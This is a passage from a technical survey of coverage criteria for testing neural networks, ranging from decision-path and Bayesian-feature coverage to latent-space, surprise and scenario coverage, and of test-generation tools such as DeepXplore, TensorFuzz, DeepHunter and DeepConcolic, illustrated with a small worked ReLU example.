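The first step is to assign every neuron a relevance score for a given input. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing technique, does this by distributing the chosen class's score backwards, layer by layer, so that the relevance scores in each layer add up to the class score. Positive scores count as evidence for the class and negative scores as evidence against it.

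The second step selects the critical decision path. In each layer, the method adds neurons in descending order of positive relevance until their total relevance exceeds a fraction α of the class score. If y is treated as a class score in the example network, the input (0.9, 0.8) gives h1 a relevance of 0.7 and h2 a relevance of −0.1, which add up to y = 0.6. With α = 0.8, the total must exceed 0.48, so the path consists of h1 alone.

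Next, the method computes the paths of all the training examples and groups them by similarity into k clusters per predicted class. It merges each cluster into one abstract path, which consists of the neurons that appear in more than a fraction β of the cluster's paths.

Finally, the tester compares the path of each test with all the abstract paths of its predicted class. In each layer, the similarity is

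J = (neurons on both paths) / (neurons on at least one of the paths)

Xie and colleagues divide the range of J from 0 to 1 into m equal buckets. With n classes and L layers, structure-based coverage is

SNPC(T) = (buckets that the tests reach) / (n × k × L × m)

Activation-based coverage (ANPC) has the same denominator, but its buckets are ranges of distance. For each cluster, it takes the training example whose path is most similar to the test input's and measures the distance between the two inputs' neuron outputs along the abstract path.

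In the example network, the passing input (0.6, 0.8) and the failing input (1, 1) both have the path {h1}, so SNPC treats them alike. ANPC can separate them because h1 is 0.4 for the passing input and 1 for the failing one.

Neither formula gives the share of rules tested. To fill every bucket, a test suite needs inputs at every degree of similarity to each abstract path, even inputs that resemble none of the paths. Xie and colleagues want such inputs because a network may fail where it has learned no suitable logic. Each test reaches only one bucket per layer for each abstract path of its class, so full coverage takes at least n × m tests. With ten classes and the 200 buckets they used, that is at least 2,000 tests, so a suite of 100 cannot score above 5%.

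### Do the paths describe decisions?

Xie and colleagues tested the paths in five image classifiers by setting the outputs of selected neurons to zero. For a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.8, the average path contained 13.3% of the neurons in each layer. Switching off the path changed the prediction for every training image, whereas switching off all the other neurons changed only 1.5% of predictions. This is good evidence that the network's predictions depend mainly on the neurons in the path.

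The evidence is weaker for a VGG16 network trained on ten ImageNet classes. Even with α = 0.7, its paths contained 41.1% of the neurons, and switching off the rest changed 12.5% of predictions. Networks also differ in how much their predictions depend on the most relevant part of the path. Removing only the most relevant fifth changed 97.94% of predictions in the CIFAR-10 VGG16 network but 9.13% in a 12-layer network for the same images.

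The clusters are supposed to capture different ways of recognising the same class. On the digit classifier, the average similarity of two paths was 0.628 within a class and 0.708 within a cluster. Between different clusters of the same class it was 0.381, about the same as the 0.391 between different classes. One cluster of fours contained digits that looked rather like nines. Because clustering groups similar paths, similarity should be somewhat higher within a cluster than within a class, but on the ImageNet network it was not (0.546 within a cluster and 0.549 within a class).

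Xie and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors by replacing between 1% and 10% of a suite of 1,000 correctly classified images with misclassified or adversarial ones. The suite stayed the same size, which avoids the main weakness of the *DeepGauge* experiment. In most cases SNPC and ANPC rose with the number of errors, and did so more consistently than the other criteria. But the researchers rescaled the changes before comparing them, so the comparison shows the direction of the changes but not how large they were.

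They also measured whether coverage is higher when a test suite's predictions are spread evenly over the classes. For suites of 100 tests, the average correlation was 0.612 for SNPC and 0.601 for ANPC, compared with 0.298 for an earlier criterion based on the same relevance scores. This is partly due to the formulas, which give each class its own buckets, so a suite whose predictions all fall into one of ten classes cannot exceed 10% coverage. Still, some correlations were negative for the small suites, because inputs with the same predicted class can have quite different paths.

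The method takes longer to compute than neuron coverage but is still practical. Calculating SNPC for 1,000 images took between 9 and 120 seconds, on top of a one-off analysis of the training data. The method does not yet work for networks that predict a number rather than a class, and Xie and colleagues expect difficulty with recurrent networks, which contain loops.

### Hidden features in a Bayesian network

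In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation of Hidden Features*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) consider features the natural units of meaning in a network. They define a hidden feature as a weighted combination of the neuron values in a layer. They find these features by dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique that summarises many numbers with a few.

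They then divide the range of each feature into intervals. Two open-ended intervals at the extremes can represent values that never occurred in training, much like *DeepGauge*'s corner cases. The features become the nodes of a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with tables of probabilities. Each table gives the probability that a feature falls in each of its intervals, given every combination of intervals in the previous layer.

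To measure a test suite, Berthier and colleagues keep the diagram and recalculate the tables from the tests. Feature coverage is

BFCov = average over features of (intervals that at least a share ε of the tests reach) / (number of intervals)

where ε is a small number. The result can fall as a suite grows. With ε = 0.01, one test in a rare interval is enough in a suite of 100, but not after someone adds another 100 tests elsewhere.

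Feature-dependence coverage (BFdCov) measures how well tests cover the links between layers. It counts the table entries with a conditional probability of at least ε, excluding the first layer, which has no layer before it. Entries for an interval that the tests never reach also count as covered, because feature coverage already accounts for that gap. Multiplying the two measures gives a combined score. In an example from Berthier and colleagues, four features have tables of eight entries each. Two tables are fully covered and two have one uncovered entry each, so BFdCov is 15/16, or about 94%, while feature coverage is 100%.

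Full dependence coverage may be impossible. In the example network, suppose the features are the sums inside h1 and h2, the next layer is y, and all three are split at zero. Three of the eight resulting combinations can never occur.

| Neurons on | y ≤ 0 | y > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | possible | impossible |
| h1 only | impossible | possible |
| h2 only | possible | impossible |
| both | possible | possible |

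Because unreached intervals are exempt, adding tests that exercise more of the network can lower the score. The three tests (0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.4) never make y positive. They reach five of the six intervals, so feature coverage is 83.3%. They produce three of the table's entries, and the four entries for y > 0 count automatically, so dependence coverage is 7/8 and the combined score is 72.9%. Adding (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.8) raises feature coverage to 100%, but the exemption no longer applies, so dependence coverage drops to 5/8 and the combined score falls to 62.5%.

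Berthier and colleagues used their criteria to guide test generation for small digit classifiers, with 360 runs of up to 100 steps for each of the two kinds of coverage. In the feature coverage runs, between 10% and 60% of the steps produced a new test. Coverage rose in jumps and often stopped rising for long periods, because moving a test closer to an uncovered interval does not increase coverage until the test falls inside it. The runs found adversarial examples, mostly when the features had the additional intervals outside the training range. This suggests that looking for feature values that training never produced is useful, but the search also kept each new image close to an existing one, as a search for adversarial examples would.

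The tables also grow quickly. With five features per layer and seven intervals per feature, the table for a single feature in the next layer has 7⁶ = 117,649 entries. A suite of 10,000 tests can cover fewer than a tenth of them. Smaller tables require fewer features or wider intervals, which brings back the problem of merged rules.

Coverage of the Bayesian network is informative about the original network only if the one is a good description of the other. Alshareef (2023), in *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, extended the Bayesian network so that it could predict labels and judged it "a decent approximator" of the original. Fidelity requires the two to agree input by input. Similar accuracy would not establish that, because two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. (The same Bayesian network can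 also flag unusual inputs while a system is in use.)

### Weighting features by importance

Plain feature coverage treats every feature as equally important. Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, in *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, object that the untested part might be vital to the network's decisions. They disturb one feature at a time and measure how far the probabilities in the Bayesian network move. A feature's weight is its share of the total movement:

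w(f) = (distance after disturbing f) / (sum of the distances for all features)

Weighted coverage replaces the plain average with

WFCov = sum over features of w(f) × (share of f's intervals that the tests reach often enough)

These weights measure sensitivity, not support. A feature can have a large weight even if the intervals that matter for safety occur very rarely.

The experiments used two classifiers, one for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 89.03% accuracy, and one for CIFAR-10, with 81.00%. Of 256 runs with the unweighted criteria, 254 had not reached full coverage after 100 steps, and the typical final score was about 0.87. Alshareef and colleagues report higher final coverage with the weighted criteria. But the two scores use different scales, and the same suite can score differently on each, so the higher coverage does not show that the weighted tests are more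 thorough.

In one pair of runs, the unweighted run generated 25 non-adversarial tests, reached two new intervals and raised its score from 0.8095 to 0.8413. The weighted run generated 27, reached three new intervals and raised its score from 0.8409 to 0.8964. With nine features and seven intervals each, each interval adds 1/63, or about 0.016, to the unweighted score. Three intervals would therefore have raised an unweighted score by about 0.048, while the weighted run's score rose by 0.056. Most of its advantage over the unweighted run came from reaching a third interval, and the rest came from one interval having a greater weight. The unweighted run found one adversarial example and the weighted run found three, which is too few to tell which criterion is better at finding them.

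### Features of language models

A sparse autoencoder is a second model that describes a language model's internal values in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often interpret these features, which makes them plausible units for coverage. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage over the features relevant to a task. Its aim is to synthesise diverse data, but a tester could apply the same measure to a test suite.

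*Less is Enough* also compares this with a coarser approach that groups the model's internal values into clusters and counts a feature as covered when its cluster is. The coarser approach can count missing features as covered, which is the same problem as with merged rules. The paper's proof that the autoencoder measures coverage exactly is less informative, because the paper defines coverage by the autoencoder's own features.

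*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that an autoencoder recovers a concept less reliably if the concept was absent or extremely rare in the autoencoder's training data. Such a concept may never become a unit, so a test suite could cover every feature on the list without testing it.

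## The case for covering the situations a network will meet

Safety requirements are about events in the world. A self-driving car has to stop for a pedestrian on a wet road at night, whichever neurons are active and whatever rules its network has learned. On this view, testers should judge a test suite by the situations it represents, and define the units of coverage from the network's inputs or surroundings, not from its interior.

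Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, ask what it means for a neuron to be uncovered and what a tester should do about it, questions that have no agreed answer. A gap in the situations tested, such as "no test shows a pedestrian at night", is easier to interpret, and the tester knows what data to collect.

Situations also stay the same when the network changes. Developers may retrain a network every day, and Byun and colleagues point out that small changes to its weights can invalidate earlier coverage figures. They still want testers to use both approaches, because tests based on a program's structure are good at finding implementation mistakes but can overlook a missing function.

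### Counting combinations of features

A situation is a combination of features, such as the weather, the light and the type of road. With ten features that can each take three values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 full combinations. Combinatorial coverage avoids this growth by counting combinations of only t features at a time. For k features with v values each, the number of units is

C(k, t) × vᵗ

For pairs of features (t = 2), this gives 45 × 9 = 405 units. A unit is exercised when at least one test contains that pair of values. Each test contains 45 pairs, so full pairwise coverage takes at least nine tests and in practice a few more.

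The method assumes that failures depend on only a few features at once. The example network fails only when both inputs are high. A tester could divide x1 and x2 into equal intervals and pick each test at random within the required intervals.

| Coverage required | Tests | Chance of finding a failure | Chance with as many random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| every interval of each input, ten intervals | 10 | 3.75% | 3.7% |
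| every pair of intervals, ten intervals | 100 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| every pair of intervals, twenty intervals | 400 | 100% | 77.7% |

The first row assumes that the tester pairs the intervals at random. Covering the inputs separately is no better than random testing, because nothing requires a test in which both are high. Covering pairs helps, and with twenty intervals every point in the top corner cell is a failure, except along its lower edge. As with the sections of a neuron's range, the tester does not know in advance how fine the division has to be. Full pairwise coverage could also miss a failure that requires three features to coincide.

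### Learning the features from data

Nobody has a complete list of the features of a photograph, but Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) argue in *Input Distribution Coverage* that a network's training data implicitly define one. To extract it, researchers train a second model, usually a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pushes each number towards a bell-shaped normal distribution. The possible combinations of these numbers form the latent space, in which nearby points represent similar images.

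Manifold combination coverage, the criterion of Byun and colleagues, divides each of d latent dimensions into k intervals that hold equal shares of the training data:

MCC(T) = (cells that contain at least one test) / kᵈ

*Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (Byun, 2022) gives an example with 45 handwritten digits and a grid of 10 × 10 cells. The digits fall into 34 of the 100 cells, so coverage is 34%. Two very similar digits share a cell and count once. The decoder can also draw an image for an empty cell. For one such cell, it drew a zero that looked different from the zeros already in the suite, so a tester could see what kind of image was missing.

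Byun used nine networks to compare this criterion with several that use the network's interior. Three of the networks classified handwritten digits, three classified CIFAR-10 images, and three predicted steering angles from dashboard photographs. For each criterion, Byun went through the same pool of inputs in the same order and kept those that raised that criterion's coverage, up to 10,000 tests.

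The results depended heavily on the task. On digits, manifold coverage was worse than random selection at exposing failures, which made up 7.1% to 7.7% of the tests it selected and 11.0% to 11.5% of randomly selected tests. For two of the three CIFAR-10 networks, it made almost no difference. On the driving task, 40.0% to 65.0% of the tests selected by the version with six intervals per dimension were failures, compared with 16.0% to 17.4% for random selection. That version also beat every other criterion in the comparison.

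The driving images in the pool came from a different environment than the training images, and Byun suggests this is one reason why criteria that reward novelty did well there. On that task, manifold coverage also produced test suites with a range of steering angles closer to that of the training data. But when Byun retrained the networks on the selected tests, manifold coverage did worse on average than the criteria based on the networks' internals.

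Seven dimensions with six intervals each give 279,936 cells, so 10,000 tests can cover at most 3.6% of them. The criterion is therefore more useful for choosing between tests than for deciding when to stop testing.

### Discarding unrealistic inputs

Dola and colleagues identify several weaknesses in an earlier version of manifold coverage. Some latent dimensions hardly vary from image to image and carry only noise. Some cells almost never contain realistic images. An encoder also assigns a latent point to any input, so an image of random noise can raise coverage. And the number of full combinations is on the order of 10⁸¹ for some of their datasets.

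Input Distribution Coverage (IDC) addresses these problems in stages. A filter first discards tests that are unlike the training data. In most experiments with a filter, it briefly retrains an encoder on each test separately. If retraining makes the test look much more probable, the original model described it poorly, and the filter rejects it. The encoder then converts the remaining tests into latent points, and IDC drops the noise dimensions.

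Next, the tester chooses a target density, such as 0.9999, which is the share of the latent distribution that the tests should cover. In a normal distribution with many dimensions, most points lie at some distance from the centre, so this share takes the form of a shell, and the method ignores points outside it. Finally, it divides each dimension into intervals of equal probability and calculates

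IDC(T) = (t-way combinations that the remaining tests contain) / (t-way combinations that occur within the shell)

Dola and colleagues illustrate this with four images from dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes on a black background. The filter rejects one image, which is all black. Five useful dimensions with four intervals each give 20 units to cover when t = 1, and the other three images cover 11 of them, or 55%. The decoder then generates two more images from the missing intervals, which raises coverage to 100%.

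The main experiments used t = 3 and 20 intervals. With six latent dimensions, that gives up to 20 × 8,000 = 160,000 combinations, and the standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 59.3% of them. The researchers chose 20 intervals so that no standard test set would exceed 80%, leaving room for improvement. That is sensible for an experiment, but it means 59.3% is not an absolute measure of how complete the test set is.

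The best evidence that IDC measures variety comes from dSprites, where the true features are known. In one comparison, adding about 12,300 images of shapes in a new size raised median coverage from 60.6% to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 images of sizes already present raised it only to 63.2%. Before coverage levelled off, the smaller but more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. The effect did not hold for rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so some new rotations produced no new images.

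The evidence on failures is much weaker. Dola and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of failing inputs in a suite. But they built each suite by adding images to the previous one, so neither number could fall. Two quantities that both rise at every step have a rank correlation of exactly 1, whatever the reason for the rise, so the number of tests in a suite would have correlated with failures as well as coverage did.

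Another experiment added tests from up to nine generation techniques to the standard test sets. IDC rose by more than 1% in 20 of 25 cases, and strong neuron activation coverage did so in 6. So IDC responds to a wider range of new tests, although the overall difference between the two criteria was not statistically significant.

The researchers also split the digits by the direction in which they tilt. IDC was 36.3% and 32.8% for the two parts, compared with 59.3% for the full set. Mutation scores, which measure the share of deliberately flawed versions of a network that the tests detect, were 100%, 93.3% and 100%, so the missing tilt barely affected them. However, some of the drop in IDC is due to each part having fewer images than the full set.

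The result also depends on the autoencoder. For CIFAR-10, different autoencoders had between 11 and 63 useful dimensions, which means between 1.3 million and 318 million three-way combinations before the method removes those outside the shell. IDC percentages are comparable only between networks tested with the same autoencoder and settings. The filter is also slow, taking almost all of the two and a quarter hours needed to process 10,000 digits, though a simpler filter cut the time for CIFAR-10 from 11,047 seconds to 893.

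### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Surprise coverage also measures the variety of the inputs, but it judges them using the network's internals. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, reason that networks are more likely to make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, so a good test suite should range from familiar to quite unfamiliar inputs.

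For a classifier, the method records the neuron outputs for a test x and finds r, the training example with the most similar outputs among those that the network assigns to the same class. It then finds s, the example closest to r among those that the network assigns to other classes. The surprise of x is

DSA(x) = (distance from x to r) / (distance from r to s)

where all distances are between neuron outputs. For the coverage score, the tester divides the range from zero to a chosen upper limit into n equal bands and takes the share that the tests reach. For networks that predict a number, Kim and colleagues offer a version that estimates how densely the training data lie around the test's neuron outputs.

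Suppose the example network has two classes, "y > 0" and "y ≤ 0", and its training data are the four sample inputs from the table of activation patterns. The failing input (1, 1) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The only training example in its class is (0.6, 0.8), whose activations are 0.6 away. The nearest example of the other class is 0.4 from that training example, so the surprise is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For the passing input (0.7, 0.8), the surprise is 0.25. With an upper limit of 2 and four bands, these two tests cover two of the bands, or 50%.

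Suppose the training data had also included (0.95, 0.9) and training had produced the same weights. The surprise of (1, 1) would fall to about 0.22, and both tests would be in the lowest band. The network would still fail on (1, 1), so a network can fail on an unsurprising input.

The upper limit is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising, and very surprising inputs may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. The bands also combine very different situations. A foggy road and a road at night can be equally far from the training data and fall into the same band, so testing either counts as covering both. In Byun's comparison, however, surprise coverage selected the highest share of failures on digits, at up to 26.6%.

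Because the measure uses neuron outputs, it changes with the network. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, found that retraining the same network from a different random start can change the measure considerably. Results also depend on the choice of layer. In one case they cite, the best layer scored 0.99 at detecting unusual inputs and another layer of the same network scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They also note that comparing every test with every training example quickly becomes impractical for large datasets.

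### Scenarios for automated driving

Testers of automated vehicles can list many of the relevant features themselves. A scenario is a short episode, described by the road, the conditions, the other road users and what each of them does. A list with four road types, three kinds of weather, three light levels, five kinds of road user and six manoeuvres gives 1,080 full combinations and 173 pairs of values. Scenario coverage is the share of these combinations or pairs that the tests include. A tester can identify a missing pair, such as a cyclist in fog, and build it in a simulator.

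Many features vary continuously, however, such as the curve of a road or the distance between vehicles. Instance-space measures handle these by describing each scenario with a set of measurements and projecting them onto a plane, where similar scenarios lie close together. Coverage is the area that the tests span as a share of the area that possible scenarios occupy. Large gaps are easy to see on the plane, but two scenarios that differ in an important way can land on the same spot. An outline drawn around the tests can also hide gaps. In the example network, four tests at the corners of the unit square would give 100% coverage even though nothing between them had been tested.

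If developers take their scenarios from recorded traffic, they also need to know how complete the recordings are. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the scenario types that occur exactly once:

P(the next scenario is of a new type) ≈ (types recorded exactly once) / (scenarios recorded)

If 10,000 recorded scenarios include 50 types that occur only once, about one in 200 further scenarios will be of an unrecorded type. The estimate assumes that future traffic resembles the recorded traffic, so recordings from summer cannot support a claim about winter. It also depends on how finely the developers define a type, since a collection looks more complete when the types are broad.

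### When a feature is missing

The denominator of each of these percentages comes from a list of features or from data. A feature missing from the list or the data is also missing from the denominator, so it does not lower the score.

Suppose a test suite covers all 405 pairs of values for the ten features discussed above, but the testers overlooked an eleventh feature, the road surface, which can be dry, wet or icy. If every test took place on a dry road, the testers would report 100% coverage, even though the suite covers only 435 of the 495 pairs for eleven features (87.9%) and none of the 60 that involve a wet or icy road.

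A learned latent space has the same problem. If no training image shows snow, nothing in training leads the autoencoder to represent it. The encoder then places a snowy road in a cell meant for other roads, unless a filter discards the image first. *TEASMA* (2023), which proposes another way to assess test suites, notes that IDC measures coverage only for inputs that follow the training distribution, whereas criteria based on the network's internals count other inputs too.

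Dola and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a network is intended for a certain range of inputs and inputs from outside that range would inflate the score. The argument is convincing when the network classifies digits and the input is a photograph of a dog. It is less convincing when the network drives a car and the input shows snow, because the car may well meet snow even though the training data contain none. The filter has no information about which unfamiliar inputs will occur in use. Filters also differ in what they accept. Of the same 2,000 generated images, three filters accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845.

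A better reply is that a latent space can represent new combinations of familiar features. If the training data contain cyclists and fog but never a cyclist in fog, the latent space may still have a cell for that combination, and a decoder may be able to generate it. Testers can also aim for rare inputs. Dola and colleagues suggest measuring coverage between two shells that together contain only 0.000009 of the probability, and Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) developed a way to generate rare and varied tests from the latent space. With both approaches, testers can reach unusual versions of what the data contain, but they can't add a feature that the data lack.

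The definition of manifold coverage also allows a tester to build the latent space from broader data than the network's training set. Snow would then count among the situations to be covered even if the network had never trained on it, provided that someone had thought to collect data on it. Surprise coverage can respond to an unfamiliar input that nobody anticipated, but a high surprise value does not identify the missing feature.

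Byun's driving experiment suggests that discarding unfamiliar inputs can cause testers to miss failures. Manifold coverage, used without a filter, worked best on images from an environment that the training data did not represent. A strict filter might have removed some of the images that exposed failures. Testers who use a filter can still run the rejected inputs that could plausibly occur and report separately how many failed.

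## How tests are generated and chosen to raise coverage

A coverage criterion identifies the units that no test has reached, but it does not supply inputs that reach them. Finding such inputs is an optimisation problem. Given a test suite T, the tester looks for a new input x that makes

gain(x) = coverage(T with x added) − coverage(T)

as large as possible, subject to two conditions. The input has to be valid, such as an image that a camera could have taken. The tester also has to know the right answer for it, or at least have a way to recognise a wrong one, because otherwise the new test can raise coverage but cannot reveal a failure.

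Coverage is hard to optimise directly because it stays flat until an input reaches a new unit and then jumps. DeepXplore, which introduced neuron coverage, instead optimises a quantity that changes gradually. Fuzzers make many random changes to inputs and keep the useful ones, and concolic testing calculates an input that reaches a chosen unit. Guo and colleagues note that all such methods rely on the assumption that higher coverage makes tests more likely to reveal errors.

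### Following a gradient

The gradient of a neuron's value shows which small change to the input raises that value fastest. In the example network, the sum inside h1 is x1 + x2 − 1, which rises equally with both inputs, so its gradient is (1, 1).

Suppose a tester wants a test with h1 above 0.9 and starts at (0.6, 0.7). Each step raises both inputs by 0.1, up to a limit of 1. The search visits (0.6, 0.7), (0.7, 0.8), (0.8, 0.9), (0.9, 1) and (1, 1), and h1 goes from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The search takes the last step because h1 is exactly 0.9 at the fourth input. Since h2 is off throughout, y equals h1, so y is 1 at the last input, which violates the requirement that y never exceeds 0.9.

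The search found this failure without using the requirement, but that was partly luck. Starting from (0.9, 0.53), the same procedure reaches its target at (1, 0.93), where h1 is 0.93, but y is only 0.86 there, so the network passes the test.

The choice of target also affects what the search finds. If the target is only to activate every neuron, then after the input (0.6, 0.7) only h2 remains. The output of h2 is flat at zero there, so its gradient is zero, and the search has to use the gradient of the sum inside the neuron, x1 − x2, instead. That gradient is (1, −1), and one step along it leads to (0.7, 0.6), which activates h2. Neuron coverage is now 100%, so the search stops, and the largest output found is 0.3.

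### DeepXplore's joint objective

Pei and colleagues combined the search for unused neurons with a search for disagreement between networks, which removes the need for labels. Their algorithm starts from an unlabelled input, called a seed, that all the networks assign to the same class c. It picks one network at random and tries to make that network change its answer while the others keep theirs. The quantity to maximise is

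(sum of the other networks' scores for c) − λ1 × (the chosen network's score for c) + λ2 × (output of one neuron that no test has activated)

where the tester sets the weights λ1 and λ2. The algorithm calculates the gradient of this expression with respect to the input, adjusts it to keep the input realistic, takes a step and checks whether the networks now disagree. If they do, it saves the input as a test, updates the record of activated neurons and moves on to the next seed. The calculation resembles training, except that training changes the weights and leaves the input alone.

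To see how the parts interact, let network A be the example network and network B a copy with the 1 inside h1 changed to 1.2. Both classify inputs as "y > 0" or "y ≤ 0", and y is the score for "y > 0". At (0.6, 0.7), A gives 0.3 and B gives 0.1, so they agree on the class "y > 0". With B as the chosen network and λ1 = 2, the gradient of the disagreement part of the objective is (1, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (−1, −1). The coverage part, which is meant to turn on h2, adds λ2 × (1, −1). The table shows the result of one step with a step size of 0.1.

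| λ2 | New input | Output of A | Output of B | Disagreement? | h2 on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 0.6 | (0.56, 0.54) | 0.08 | −0.02 | yes | yes |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0 | −0.1 | no | yes |

If the search gives too much weight to coverage, it finds fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they ran DeepXplore on 2,000 handwritten digits, three times with the coverage weight λ2 set to 0 and three times with it set to 1. The coverage term raised neuron coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points but reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. They consider the trade-off worthwhile because the tests also became more varied. However, they measured variety as the average distance between a test and its seed, which shows how much the search changed each image but not how much the tests differ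 from one another.

The adjustment that keeps inputs realistic depends on the task. For photographs, Pei and colleagues let the search brighten or darken the whole image evenly, cover one small rectangle, or add tiny black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, the search could only add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so that the app would keep working.

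DeepXplore needs networks that differ enough for it to find inputs on which they disagree. When Pei and colleagues trained two copies of a small digit classifier on data that differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, the search took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. It took 616 steps when the data differed by 100 images, and found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when the data differed by one image.

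### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer also keeps every altered input that increases coverage and alters it further, so small changes can add up. These fuzzers have found many serious bugs in ordinary software.

*TensorFuzz* adapted the method to neural networks. Its loop has five stages:

1. **Choose a seed.** The fuzzer picks an input from its collection and favours recent additions. An input that arrived one time unit later than another is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen.
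2. **Mutate it.** For images, the fuzzer adds random noise, optionally with a limit on the total change from the original. For text, it adds, deletes or replaces a character.
3. **Run the network.** The fuzzer records the outputs of selected neurons, often only those in the last layer or the one before it.
4. **Check the result.** A function that the tester supplies decides whether the network has done something wrong.
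5. **Retain or discard.** The fuzzer looks up the most similar record of neuron outputs so far. If the distance to it exceeds a limit L, the input counts as new coverage and joins the collection.

Suppose L = 0.15 and the collection contains only the input (0.6, 0.7), for which the example network's hidden outputs are (0.3, 0). The fuzzer discards the mutation (0.65, 0.75) because its hidden outputs, (0.4, 0), are only 0.1 away. It keeps the mutation (0.8, 0.6) because its hidden outputs, (0.4, 0.2), are about 0.22 away. The score is the size of the collection, which has no natural maximum and depends on L.

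The researchers tested the fuzzer on a digit classifier with deliberately careless arithmetic that could produce an invalid number. No image in the dataset triggered the fault. The fuzzer triggered it in all ten runs, while ten runs of random search with 100,000 samples each never did. They also reduced the precision of a classifier's numbers from 32 bits to 16, as developers do to save memory. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images, but the fuzzer found disagreements on slightly altered versions of about 70% of the images it tried. Random search found none with the same number of mutations. Both tasks suit a fuzzer because a program can recognise the fault without a label.

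### How DeepHunter preserves the label

When errors can be recognised only by knowing what an image shows, mutations must not change what it shows. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) gives each new image the label of its seed, so it restricts the mutations. It can change an image's contrast, brightness, blur or noise repeatedly, but it can shift, scale, shear or rotate the image only once, because several such changes in a row are more likely to make the image unrecognisable.

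A further rule limits the changes to individual pixels. If fewer than a share α of the pixels change, each of them can take any value. Otherwise, each pixel must change by less than β × 255, where 255 is the full range of brightness. The tester chooses α and β, both between 0 and 1. The rule only roughly approximates human judgement, since changing a few pixels can matter a great deal in a small image of a digit.

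DeepHunter handles images in batches, because a network can process many at once. It mutates images more when the pixel rule still leaves them room to change, and it tends to choose batches it has not used often. It keeps a new batch if the batch raises the chosen coverage criterion. It records failing images separately and does not mutate them further.

Xie and colleagues ran it for 24 hours on each combination of seven image classifiers and six criteria. The table shows average coverage before and after these runs for five of the criteria.

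| Criterion | Seeds only | After fuzzing | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| k-multisection coverage | 28.8% | 75.8% | 47.0 | 2.6 |
| boundary coverage | 0.4% | 10.8% | 10.4 | 27 |
| strong activation coverage | 0.2% | 12.3% | 12.1 | 62 |
| top-k coverage | 41.4% | 45.6% | 4.2 | 1.1 |

Coverage grows by the largest ratios where it starts lowest. For the VGG-16 network, Xie and colleagues report that boundary coverage rose 77.5-fold, from 0.04% to 3.1%. The network has 12,426 neurons with two boundary units each, so the number of units covered rose from about 10 to about 770 of 24,852. K-multisection coverage rose by a modest ratio but gained by far the most percentage points.

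A criterion can also stop the fuzzer from making progress. On the ResNet-20 network, neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches. The fuzzer then kept no new images, so it made only single changes to the batches it already had, and it found no errors. With each of the other criteria, it found between 6,100 and 7,900 errors on the same network. A criterion has to be fine enough to count small steps as new coverage, which is one reason TensorFuzz measures distances instead of counting active neurons.

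Researchers are still developing the approach, for example in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

### Solving for a chosen target

Huang and colleagues point out that random mutation produces plenty of data but does not guarantee that any given test objective will be met, so a fuzzer may never reach a particular unit, however long it runs. Concolic testing works on one objective at a time. It combines "concrete" execution, which runs the network on actual inputs, with "symbolic" analysis, which treats the input as an unknown in a set of equations.

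*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepConcolic, a tool built on this idea. The tester writes each coverage target as a logical formula, such as "there is an input x for which h1 exceeds 0.9". The tool runs the existing tests, finds one that comes close to satisfying an unmet formula, and solves for a new input that does satisfy it. It then adds this input to the suite and repeats. It also checks the suite for adversarial examples by looking for close pairs of inputs that the network classifies differently.

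The solving step is manageable because a ReLU network is linear once its activation pattern is fixed. The tool can then use linear programming, an efficient standard method for minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. For the example network and the test (0.6, 0.7), the pattern is "h1 on, h2 off", and the problem is to find x1 and x2 that minimise the larger of the two changes, subject to

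x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0.91, x1 ≤ x2, and both inputs between 0 and 1.

The limit is 0.91 because a linear program cannot express "strictly above 0.9". The solution is (0.91, 1), where y is 0.91. This single calculation reaches the target and finds a failure that the gradient search took four steps to find.

If the suite also contains (0.9, 0.53), however, the tool may well start from that test, because its h1 of 0.43 is closer to the target than 0.3. Both neurons are on for this test, so the constraint x1 ≤ x2 becomes x1 ≥ x2. The solution is then (1, 0.91), where y is only 0.82 and the network passes, so starting closer to a coverage target does not necessarily lead to a failure.

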